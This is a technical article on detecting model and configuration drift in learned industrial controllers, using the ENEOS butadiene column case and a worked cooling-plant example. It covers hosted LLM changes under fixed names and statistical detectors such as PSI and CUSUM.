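# Drift monitoring and signed releases for AI controllers in long service

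## AI controllers and what changes over years of service

An AI controller uses a learned model to choose actions or settings for equipment, repeatedly and with feedback. The equipment, such as a distillation column, a gas-treatment unit or the cooling plant of a large site, often outlasts the software, the suppliers and the careers of the people who commissioned it. Engineers test the controller before it runs a live plant, and they approve it based on the plant's condition at the time. Afterwards, pumps wear, sensors lose their calibration, feedstock changes and people edit limits. Drift monitoring compares present operation with a period of accepted operation to detect when the plant has changed so much that the original approval no longer applies. A signed release records which model, settings and software the owner approved to run together, so that an engineer can check years later whether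 those are the files on the machine.

### The control loop and the systems around it

Every controller, learned or not, repeatedly measures, decides and acts. For example, if a tank should stay half full and a sensor reads 60%, the controller computes that the outlet valve should open a little further, a motor moves the valve, and a minute later the sensor reads 58%. Engineers call the use of that new reading feedback. It lets the controller correct for disturbances that no sensor measures directly, such as a leak. But each action also alters the plant, so a controller that goes slightly wrong produces slightly unusual readings, which it then uses to make its next decision.

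The standard method for the "decide" step is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID, which Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese maker of control systems, traces to a proposal by Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. Write e for the error, meaning the target value minus the measured value. The controller's output u is then

u = P·e + I·∫e dt + D·(de/dt)

where P weights the present error, I the error that has built up over time, and D the speed at which the error is changing. An engineer sets these three constants and can reason about each of them. A basic PID loop ties one measurement to one valve, and Yokogawa notes that it copes badly with several disturbances at once or with targets that keep moving. Advanced process control (APC) adds a layer above: a mathematical model predicts how the process will respond and passes target values down to the PID loops. On Yokogawa's account APC has trouble in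 its turn when fluids vaporise rapidly, when the composition of the material changes a lot, or when the machinery does. (Yokogawa sells an alternative to both, which is worth bearing in mind.)

That alternative is a learned policy, a function that takes in many measurements and returns one or more actions, and whose rule nobody writes down. Such policies are usually trained by reinforcement learning. A training program tries out actions, normally in a simulator, scores the results with a reward function, and adjusts the policy so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers specify what they want in the reward function, for instance by giving points for a steady level and deducting points for steam.

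Distillation is a natural candidate for this treatment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020), a tutorial, works through the example of a two-product column that responds strongly to some combinations of input changes and barely to others of the same size. Two separate loops, each tuned without accounting for the other, can easily counteract each other.

A policy of this kind usually works through the plant's distributed control system (DCS), the network of computers that reads the sensors, runs the PID loops, moves the valves and shows operators their screens and alarms. These systems are long-lived. Yokogawa (2025) says it announced its CENTUM line in 1975 as the world's first DCS and has since deployed more than 30,000 systems in over 100 countries. AI is now becoming an ordinary part of the product. According to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*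 (2026), the version on sale from 19 November 2026 supports AI control and has AI functions as standard.

The plant's safety system and interlocks do not depend on the AI being right. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a hard limit, whatever the DCS or the learned policy is commanding. Interlocks are simpler conditions. For example, one might prevent a pump from starting while its inlet valve is shut.

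Many AI models in control rooms only advise operators, so they are not controllers in this sense. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, runs AI models at its sites in Marl and Antwerp that recommend operating conditions within seconds. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that operators review the recommendations before they adjust anything. Evonik is also working on transferring the models' results automatically to its plant control systems. Once it does, the same models will become AI controllers, so the owner has to keep track of how a model is connected to the plant as well as the model itself.

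### Weights, settings, hashes, signatures, validation

A learned policy arrives at the plant as files that include its model weights, the numbers adjusted during training. There can be from a few hundred to many billions of weights, and they determine which action the policy takes for a given set of measurements. An engineer can learn almost nothing by reading them.

The configuration is everything outside the weights that somebody can set, including which sensor feeds which input, the units and ranges, the limits on each valve, and how often the controller acts. A wrong setting can make a good model control the plant badly. Suppose a temperature transmitter covers 0 to 50 °C and a technician enters its range as 0 to 100 °C. The model then receives a reading of 20 °C when the water is at 10 °C, and it responds to the wrong temperature even though its weights have not changed.

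A hash is a short fingerprint that a public procedure computes from a file. The common procedure SHA-256 always returns 256 bits, whether the file is one line of settings or a model of many gigabytes. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one digit of one weight gives a hash with no visible resemblance to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. An owner who recorded the hash at approval can recompute it in year twelve to check whether the file has changed.

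A digital signature shows who approved a file, which a hash alone cannot do. The signer uses a secret number, called the private key, to compute the signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing a new one requires the private key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved exactly these bytes, but not that they make a good controller. In practice, owners sign a manifest, which lists the files with their hashes, versions and conditions of use.

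Validation tests whether a controller is fit for a stated use under stated conditions, and those conditions are part of the result. Validating a controller on winter data with clean heat exchangers shows little about how it will perform in August with fouled ones. A controller file can therefore match its hash and carry a valid signature but have no current validation.

### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

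ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has had an AI controller on a distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant since 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, by separating it from substances with close boiling points. Operators had to hold the liquid level steady and keep the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam, and rain could upset the balance. PID and APC had not managed this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The article reports on a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in the company's production technology department. Sakura said that ENEOS chose the column for this reason and did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked.

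The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, when JSR Corporation still owned the plant. Yokogawa supplied the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Before using it at Yokkaichi, Yokogawa had tried it on a training rig of three water tanks and on a simulation of an entire chemical plant.

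The engineers trained the model in a simulator built from design information and plant data, and did not let it learn on the live column. They then checked against past operating data whether the model was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. Next, they checked it on real-time data, and Yokogawa lists veteran operators' satisfaction with the instructions as one of the tests at this stage. If the engineers found the model's behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, they went back to training.

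For the next six months, the model only proposed settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted into the DCS. The team then closed the loop. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI controlled the column for 35 days, or 840 hours, without a manual takeover or off-specification product. At their previous rate, operators would have made 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Rule-based limits constrained the model's outputs throughout, the DCS alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the AI and return to conventional control.

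The operators were not entirely at ease with stopping the AI. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study with interviews, one of the plant's staff recalled several calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The same interviews include the assurance that the plant had "no worries at all" because anyone could simply switch the AI off, but operators who felt they had to ask first were not yet fully able to use that option.

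After the test, the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance, and published accounts disagree about whether the model was changed afterwards. According to the case study, Yokogawa modified the model based on its behaviour and data analyses from ENEOS, and a new version "with even higher stability" began operation in April 2022. But Yokogawa (2023), in its joint announcement with ENEOS of the controller's formal adoption, listed as a benefit that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after modifications to the plant. A trade article in PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) also reports that the model resumed work after the shutdown without retraining.

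These accounts can be reconciled in several ways. The old model may have restarted without trouble and been replaced by the new one soon after, the modification may have changed the settings but not the weights, or "same" may mean only the same algorithm. An outsider cannot tell which, because none of the accounts gives a version number or a hash. The claim that the model tolerated changes to the plant holds only if the model itself did not change. If it did, the 35-day test and the year that followed involved different models.

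Over the following year the controller kept the column stable while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C, which a test in January and February could not have shown. The companies announced its formal adoption in March 2023. Sakura reported that by 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without model-related problems. When Yokogawa interviewed the plant's staff, the model was keeping the level within 5% of target in either direction. The staff wanted about 2% and were building another model to achieve it. If the new one failed, one of them said, "we can go right back to our current model." They very likely can, but only if somebody has kept the current model, its settings and the software that runs it in a state that will still load.

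Both companies report that the controller uses about 40% less steam than manual control did. This figure compares steam use before and after the change, and it covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level in this one column, not the whole plant's use. Everything known about the case, including this figure, comes from the operator and the supplier, and Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 article in Control Global. Four years of continued use is still decent evidence that the controller works well enough to keep, since a manufacturer has little reason to keep one that spoils its product. There is much less evidence about drift. None of these accounts contains drift statistics, such as level errors by year, a count of how often the rule-based limits cut in, or a comparison of the feedstock in 2026 with the feedstock the simulator assumed.

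Yokogawa has since taken the same algorithm to a larger site. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes several FKDPP agents working on the unit that strips acid gases from natural gas in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa took a similar approach, starting in a simulator, then moving through the unit one subsection at a time, and leaving the existing safety and interlock functions intact. The reported savings are preliminary, at 10–15% for amine and steam and roughly 5% for power.

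### A cooling plant with twenty years to run

No public case includes enough data for worked calculations, so the calculations from here on use an imaginary cooling plant. Its chillers, pumps and cooling-tower fans supply chilled water to a large site, and its owner expects it to run for 20 years. Every five minutes, a learned model reads temperatures, flows and power use, then sets the target temperature of the chilled water and the speeds of the pumps and fans. The model therefore makes 288 decisions a day, about 105,000 a year and 2.1 million over the life of the plant.

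A 35-day commissioning test would cover 10,080 decisions, about half of one per cent of the 20-year total. Suppose that one decision in 10,000 is badly wrong and that these errors are independent. The chance that the test finds none of them is 0.9999 to the power 10,080, or about 36%, yet the owner should expect about 210 over 20 years. This calculation assumes that the plant never changes, which makes the problem easier than it is in practice. In a real plant, the owner will replace a chiller, the site will add load, and the engineer who understood the original settings will retire.

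For as long as the controller runs, the owner has to keep answering three questions: whether the model still fits, exactly what is running, and what the controller may do. The first question concerns model drift, which is a growing mismatch between a deployed model and the conditions or task for which engineers validated it, or a change in the model's behaviour over time. Model drift can continue for months with no alarm, because feedback hides small errors by correcting them. The second concerns configuration drift, which is a difference between the files and settings in use and the ones the owner approved. The Yokkaichi accounts show how quickly even the people closest to a project can begin to describe its model differently. The third concerns the controller's authority, which consists of the actions it may take without a person's approval, with their limits and conditions. At the cooling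 plant, the operator on the night shift needs to know how far the model may raise the water temperature on its own, who may stop it, and which simpler controller takes over when someone does.

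## How a controller stops fitting the plant it runs

In training, a controller learns what its actions do under certain conditions. It fits the plant as long as conditions stay similar and its actions keep having the same effects. Statisticians write P(x) for how often each combination of inputs x occurs, and P(y|x) for the probability of an outcome y given those inputs. For a controller, x has to include the action as well as the measurements. In the cooling plant, x might be the outdoor temperature, the cooling load and the position of a valve, and y the water temperature five minutes later.

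P(x) changes when the owner connects a new building to the plant. Very high loads, which were rare in the training data, now occur every afternoon. The equipment responds as it always did, but the model has few examples of such loads and may choose badly. P(y|x) changes when scale builds up in a heat exchanger. The water comes out warmer than it did on many earlier days with the same weather, load and valve opening.

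When P(x) changes, the old data are still correct, and engineers only have to add examples from the new conditions. A change in P(y|x) makes some of the old data wrong, and adding new examples helps little until someone removes or discounts the wrong ones. This kind of change is also harder to detect, because the inputs may all look normal.

Much of what looks like a change in P(y|x) is a change in a variable that nobody measures, so the kind of change an engineer sees depends partly on the instruments. If a pressure sensor showed the scale building up, scale would be another input, and a model trained on both clean and dirty exchangers could account for it.

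### What changes over twenty years

Wear and fouling are the most common reasons a controller stops fitting its plant. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) lists fouling, leaks, blocked flow paths, biased sensors and degraded actuators among the faults that can quickly push a process plant out of its normal regime. Milder versions of the same faults develop over months and stay below every alarm limit. Maintenance then reverses some of them overnight, so a model retrained on data from a dirty heat exchanger is wrong once a crew cleans the exchanger.

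When a sensor drifts, the controller moves the plant off target. Suppose the chilled-water sensor reads 0.1 °C lower each year. After five years, the controller is holding the reading at its 7 °C target while the water is at 7.5 °C, and the operators' screens show no error. A new sensor removes the bias, but the model's input jumps by half a degree. If engineers retrained the model in year four, it has learned to work with the bias, so accurate readings disrupt its control.

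Weather and feedstock mostly change P(x), for example when a plant commissioned in a mild year goes through a heatwave, or when a distillation column receives material from a new supplier. New feedstock also changes P(y|x) if it differs in a component that the plant does not measure.

A change in goals alters neither distribution. Suppose the reward function in training deducted one point for each kilowatt-hour and 20 points for each hour that an office floor spent one degree too warm. The owner then turns that floor into a server room, where a warm hour can damage equipment. The model still weighs warmth against electricity at the old rate. Its sensors and predictions are still accurate, so comparing measured and predicted values will not reveal the problem. Somebody has to notice that the room's purpose has changed and realize that the reward function, written years earlier, no longer suits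 it.

Changes to the surrounding software can alter the model's inputs even when the plant stays the same. After an upgrade, the control system might round a measurement, average it over a minute instead of ten seconds, or deliver it one cycle late.

Some controllers keep learning during operation, which lets them follow slow wear but also means their behaviour can change when the plant has not. Three mild months of updates may erode what the model learned about August. Each update also changes the hash of the weights file, so the file the owner approved is soon no longer the one in use. The engineers at Yokkaichi avoided these problems by keeping all training off the live column. An owner who allows learning needs a way to revalidate a controller that keeps changing.

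Vela and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, measured how learned models age without retraining. They took 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, trained four standard types of model on past data, and tested them on later data. Quality fell with time in 91% of cases. Some models worsened gradually, while others held steady for a long time and then failed abruptly. The 91% figure depends on which datasets the researchers chose and on their decision never to retrain, so it is not a failure rate for industry. The models also only made predictions and did not act on the systems they predicted.

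### How feedback hides the loss

When a model only makes predictions, an error is visible as soon as the outcome arrives. In a control loop, the same kind of error triggers a correction, which can hide the error.

Take one branch of the cooling plant, where a conventional PID loop opens a valve to hold a temperature at the target that the learned model has set. The delivered cooling is

q = g × u

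where u is the valve opening in percent and g is the cooling gained per percent of opening. With a demand of 72 kW and g at 0.9 kW per percent, the valve sits at 72 / 0.9 = 80%. As fouling lowers g, the temperature begins to creep up, and the loop opens the valve until q is back at 72 kW.

| Loss of g | g (kW per %) | Valve opening | Delivered cooling | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | 80% | 72 kW | none |
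| 10% | 0.810 | 89% | 72 kW | none |
| 15% | 0.765 | 94% | 72 kW | none |
| 20% | 0.720 | 100% | 72 kW | none |
| 25% | 0.675 | 100% | 67.5 kW | 4.5 kW |
| 30% | 0.630 | 100% | 63 kW | 9 kW |

Until g has fallen by 20%, the temperature record looks the same as on the first day. After that, the valve is at its limit and cannot compensate for further loss. If the branch holds 5,000 kg of water, a shortfall of 4.5 kW warms it by about 0.8 °C an hour at first. If fouling removes 1% of the original g each month, an engineer who watches only the temperature sees twenty normal months and then what looks like a sudden failure.

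In practice the trouble would probably start earlier, on a hot day. The fully open valve could deliver 90 kW when clean, but after a 15% loss it can deliver only 76.5 kW. An afternoon that needs 80 kW, which the plant once met with the valve 89% open, now leaves the plant 3.5 kW short, and the operators will be tempted to blame the weather.

The learned model may also lack this information. The PID loop beneath it does the compensating, and if the model's inputs describe the plant as a whole and not this valve, they don't show that the reserve has gone. The model may then set a target for colder water than the plant can make. Vyas and colleagues describe how a target can be a valid number and still be out of reach because the cooling is already at its limit. In such a case, they suggest, reducing throughput may be better than demanding more cooling.

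The fouling still shows in the valve opening, though no longer in the temperature. At a load of 72 kW, the valve is now 94% open, where it used to be 80% open. In the notation above, fouling changed P(y|x), and the feedback then changed P(x), because the valve opening is part of x. Statistical tests for drift therefore need a record of the controller's actions as well as the temperatures it achieved.

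### Data shaped by the controller's own actions

An engineer can misread the logs even when they record every action. Over the twenty months in which the valve moved from 80% to 100%, each extra percent of opening added between 0.72 and 0.9 kW of cooling. But the loop opened the valve just enough to offset the fall in g, so delivered cooling stayed at 72 kW. If the engineer estimates g by fitting a line through these points, the line is flat, and opening the valve appears to add no cooling.

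Varied weather can make this worse. The valve opens widest on the hottest days, when the water also tends to be slightly warm, so wide openings coincide with warm water in the logs. A model carelessly retrained on these logs could learn that opening the valve heats the water, and would then close it in a heatwave.

The logs also have gaps, because they record outcomes only for the actions the controller took. If the model wrongly rates low fan speeds as inefficient, the controller avoids them, and the logs never include the data that would correct the error. Manual operation adds some variety, because different shifts have different habits. After a site hands control from its operators to an AI, as Yokkaichi did, it keeps collecting data, but the new data covers a narrower range of behaviour each year.

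The remedy is to try other settings on purpose, for instance by moving the valve a few percent for half an hour and recording the response. This lowers efficiency slightly and is safest while the plant still has some reserve. Once the valve is at 100%, the owner can no longer test the effect of opening it further.

### Hosted language models under an unchanged name

The causes so far arise on the owner's site, where the owner can inspect the equipment and hash the model's files. If a controller calls a hosted large language model (LLM), that model runs on a provider's computers, and the plant's software exchanges text with it through an application programming interface (API). The owner cannot inspect the model and has no weights file to hash.

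Vyas and colleagues propose such an arrangement to help plants recover from faults. The LLM suggests a recovery action, and a separate validator checks it against rules or a simulation before any equipment moves. After a fixed number of rejections, an engineered fallback takes over. The researchers consider LLMs too unpredictable to control equipment directly, and warn that cloud models may change without notice even though they have version names.

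Providers have many reasons to change a model or how they serve it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions safety updates, further training, new system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text) and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money. Different graphics processors or driver software can also alter the output. Even at one moment, a model's name doesn't determine what a customer gets. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports large differences in stability between providers of the same nominal model, and within single providers.

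Early evidence of how much an update can change a model comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. One test used 1,000 whole numbers, half of them prime. GPT-4 classified 84.0% correctly in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 no longer reasoned step by step when asked to, and it answered "not prime" almost every time. Because half the numbers were prime, always giving that answer scores 50% regardless of the model's ability at arithmetic.

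Their programming test is closer to a controller's situation because the answers went straight to software. An automatic judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's solutions to 50 problems in March and 10% in June. The June version had added formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% passed, so the code itself had improved. A plant program that expects only a number could fail in the same way after an upgrade to a better model.

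Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that customers could tell apart, so their results do not show a model changing under a fixed name. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) provide closer evidence in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They tested how ChatGPT-5 responds to users with delusional ideas in early October 2025, and compared the results with a mid-August benchmark run that used the same API name. In August, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing a delusion outnumbered helpful ones about ten to one, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The comparison rests on 14 opening prompts, and the name ended in "-latest", so customers could expect updates. A plant owner should not rely on such a name, but software written in a hurry often uses one.

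*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, published in October 2026, fairly criticizes the studies it reviews, including both of these, for not stating the smallest change their methods could detect. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, did measure their method's sensitivity. They tested it on deliberately altered copies of five models and found that it could detect a single step of further training. They then sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single provider, and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token (a word or part of a word).

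The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If that rate held for 20 years, a controller would go through about 17 changes. The rate varied widely, though, and they found no changes on any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, so a service can change even when its model is public. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two declined to give details and two did not reply, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

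Changes can also come and go within days. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. He identified three service changes that shifted the answers with little or no trace in the interface. On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5's stated training cutoff was later than usual, and its judgments changed on exactly those days. An engineer who tested it on the 17th and the 22nd could have missed the episode. Apart from the three changes, the answers drifted only slowly. Vasilyev used consumer chat services, which providers alter more freely than their APIs, and he asked about politics.

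#### Faults in the provider's servers and software

Outsiders can seldom learn why a hosted model changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is valuable because it is the developer's own account of why Claude models gave worse answers in August and early September 2025. The company attributed the decline entirely to infrastructure problems.

The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing sent more of them to those servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

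On 25 August a misconfiguration on another group of servers began giving high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. Another deployment at about the same time exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. An earlier workaround had been masking the bug, but the engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Anthropic did not report what share of requests either fault affected.

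In the worst hour, when 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, a controller that called the model every five minutes would have had about two of its 12 calls sent to the wrong servers. But routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so one plant might have had no bad answers that hour while another had a run of them. Misrouting also varied by channel, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

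Anthropic gave several reasons why its checks missed the faults. Its evaluations were noisy and did not capture what users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. As with the valve in the cooling plant, a good final result hides the extra correction needed to reach it. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the load-balancing change.

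Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its production systems. In March and April 2026 it had trouble again, this time in the software around the model. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. An owner who called the model directly through the API would have avoided all three problems, but one who had built on the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for writing software agents, would not have.

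Software that the owner installs can cause similar trouble. Many systems use a translation layer so that one program can call models from several providers. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, a 2026 study of such layers, catalogues 18 ways translation silently loses information and tests ten of them on live models. Nine of the ten changed at least one measured outcome. Four of them cut compliance with the tested instruction from 30 out of 30 to zero on both Gemini models in the study. In another test, one Claude model rejected ten calls because they contained a setting it no longer supported. When the translation layer left the setting out, all ten succeeded, but the engineer lost the error message that would have shown the setting had no effect.

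## Detecting drift from operating data

In the fouled cooling branch, the valve opening showed the loss long before the temperature did. But the opening also varies hourly with the weather and the load, so an engineer needs a way to tell a lasting change from normal variation and then find what caused the change.

### Signals to record

| Signal | What can shift it | What it can miss | When it arrives |
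|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as load and weather | New buildings, new feedstock, a failed sensor | Wear that leaves the inputs alone | At once |
| Residuals | Wear, fouling, changed software | A change in what the owner wants | At the next reading |
| Control effort: valve openings, fan speeds, power | Fouling, weak actuators | Changes that cost no extra effort | At once |
| Constraint violations | Serious loss of capacity | Everything the plant's reserve still covers | Late |
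| Operator overrides | Behaviour that operators distrust | Slow change that operators get used to | Irregularly |
| Quality measurements | Real loss of performance | Short episodes between samples | After hours or weeks |

A residual is a measured value minus the value that a model predicted. For the cooling branch, the clean plant needs a valve opening of q / 0.9, which is 80% for a load of 72 kW. If the valve stands at 84%, the residual is 4 percentage points. Subtracting the prediction removes most of the effect of load and weather, so the residual is easier to monitor than the raw opening. The prediction must come from a plant model that engineers fitted to a period of accepted operation and then froze. The controller often cannot supply it, because a learned policy returns actions and need not predict anything.

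No single signal is enough to detect drift. If a chilled-water sensor drifts half a degree low, the controller leaves the water too warm. Warmer water takes less power to make, so control effort falls and the plant looks slightly more efficient. Exposing the error requires an independent measurement, such as a reading from a calibrated thermometer in the pipe. Override counts can also miss operators' concerns. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI were plainly uneasy, but an override log would have recorded nothing unless they stopped it.

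Quality measurements are the closest to what the owner cares about, but they arrive late. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured how much this delay slows detection. One detector found a change in P(y|x) after 1,300 samples when outcomes were prompt, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 samples late. A laboratory that takes a week to report a purity result adds a week to the detection time. The delay did not slow detection of changes in P(x), which does not require outcomes.

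### Comparing recent data with a reference period

The reference period is the stretch of accepted operation that engineers compare later data with. For a cooling plant, it should cover a full year so that engineers don't mistake seasonal changes, such as the difference between March and August, for drift.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one variable at a time. For every value v, it calculates the fraction of readings at or below v in each of the two periods, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two fractions. Suppose 40% of reference loads but only 25% of recent loads were at or below 60 kW, and this is the largest gap. The statistic is then 0.15. With 200 independent readings in each set, chance produces a gap above 0.136 only 5% of the time, so the difference is significant. With a month of five-minute readings in each set, or 8,640 readings, the limit drops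 to 0.021. The weather in any two months is hardly ever that similar, so the test would report a difference nearly every month, and these differences would be real but useless for detecting drift.

The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, sorts readings into bins, usually ten, and adds up

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of reference readings in bin i and aᵢ the share of recent ones. A common rule puts the alarm at 0.2. If one bin grows from 10% to 20% of the readings and five others shrink from 10% to 8%, the PSI is 0.09 and no alarm sounds.

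Both methods test each variable separately, so they can miss a change in the relationship between variables. Loads and valve openings might each cover their usual ranges, for example, while a given load now needs a wider opening. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole combinations of readings using a kernel, a function whose value is near 1 for two similar combinations and near 0 for two different ones. The squared MMD is the average kernel value within the reference data, plus the average within the recent data, minus twice the average between them. If both sets come from the same distribution, these terms cancel, apart from sampling noise.

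Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran these methods for 30 simulated days on a standard income dataset with 14 variables, without introducing any drift. PSI raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, about 12 days with 150, 1.6 days with 200, and none with 300 or more. Random variation explains much of this. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/n, where n is the number of recent records. That is 0.18 at 50 records, just under the alarm threshold, and 0.045 at 200.

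The study's other results need more caution. The KS test gave false alarms on only 0.2 to 0.4 days in 30 at the smaller batch sizes, although a 5% test on a single variable should give about 1.5. Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests, greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed tables list identical counts with and without it. When Singh shifted one variable, the KS test flagged up to 90% of the affected days, while MMD with its default kernel flagged almost none, which is a reason not to leave MMD on its default settings.

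A shift in the inputs need not harm control. A mild summer, for example, changes the distribution of outdoor temperatures but makes the plant's work easier. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on several distorted versions. Blurring and scribbling over the digits visibly changed the images, but only moving the digits within the frame, arguably the mildest distortion to a human reader, was consistently harmful. The size of an input shift is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does, and engineers who retrain at every input alarm will do a lot of unnecessary work.

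### Adding up small deviations

A slow fault produces many small deviations in the same direction, none of them alarming alone. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954, adds them up. First convert each residual to

z = (residual − reference mean) / reference standard deviation

so that z scatters around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 while the plant is normal. Now suppose a fault would shift the mean of z to some value δ. If z is normally distributed, the probability of a reading under the fault, divided by its probability under normal operation, has the logarithm

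δz − δ²/2 = δ × (z − δ/2)

For independent readings these logarithms add. Dividing by δ leaves a running sum of z − k, with k = δ/2. In normal operation each term averages −k, so the sum would sink for years, and a later fault would first have to bring it back up. The chart therefore never lets the sum fall below zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, states the sense in which k = δ/2 is the best choice: among charts with equally frequent false alarms, it detects a shift of size δ soonest. To look for a shift of one standard deviation, engineers set k = 0.5, often with h = 5. Eight readings show how it works:

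| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| S | 0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

The eighth reading triggers the alarm, although no reading was more than two standard deviations from the mean.

Engineers judge such a chart by its average run length, the average number of samples before an alarm. According to tables from the statistical software company SAS, the formula above gives a false alarm every 931 samples on average when k = 0.5 and h = 5. It only detects upward shifts, so most owners run a second sum for downward ones. Running both doubles the rate of false alarms to one every 465 samples. A true shift of one standard deviation takes about 10.4 samples to detect with one sum or two.

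The time between false alarms and the time to detect a shift both depend on the sampling rate. On five-minute readings, a false alarm comes every 465 samples, or about 39 hours, which adds up to some 4,500 in 20 years, and the shift is detected in 52 minutes. On daily averages, a false alarm comes every 465 days, or about 16 times in 20 years, and detection takes ten days. An owner who runs upper and lower charts on six independent daily signals can expect a false alarm about every 78 days.

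Other settings trade one property for another, as the same tables show for upper and lower charts together:

| k | h | Samples between false alarms | Samples to find a shift of 0.5 | Of 1 | Of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 465 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1,277 | 51 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 1,036 | 37 | 14.1 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 358 | 68 | 13.4 | 3.3 |

For fouling, the option in the third row looks best. It detects a half-deviation shift as fast as the first, with fewer than half the false alarms. It takes a few more samples to detect a sudden fault, but that delay is acceptable because other alarms will catch the fault.

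In the cooling branch, suppose the daily average of the valve residual normally has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Fouling at 1% a month widens the valve opening by about 0.8 points, or 0.4 standard deviations, in the first month and by slightly more each month after that. A daily CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would typically raise an alarm after about two months, when the exchanger has lost about 2% of its cooling and the valve is near 82% open. The temperature would have looked normal for another year and a half.

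### Readings that depend on one another

All these run lengths assume independent, normally distributed samples, but plant readings seldom meet both conditions. *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) explains that if a sensor samples faster than the process absorbs a disturbance, successive readings all contain the same disturbance. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. *The development and evaluation of CUSUM-based control charts for an AR(1) process* lists chemical plants, refineries, smelters and nuclear reactors among the places where researchers have found it.

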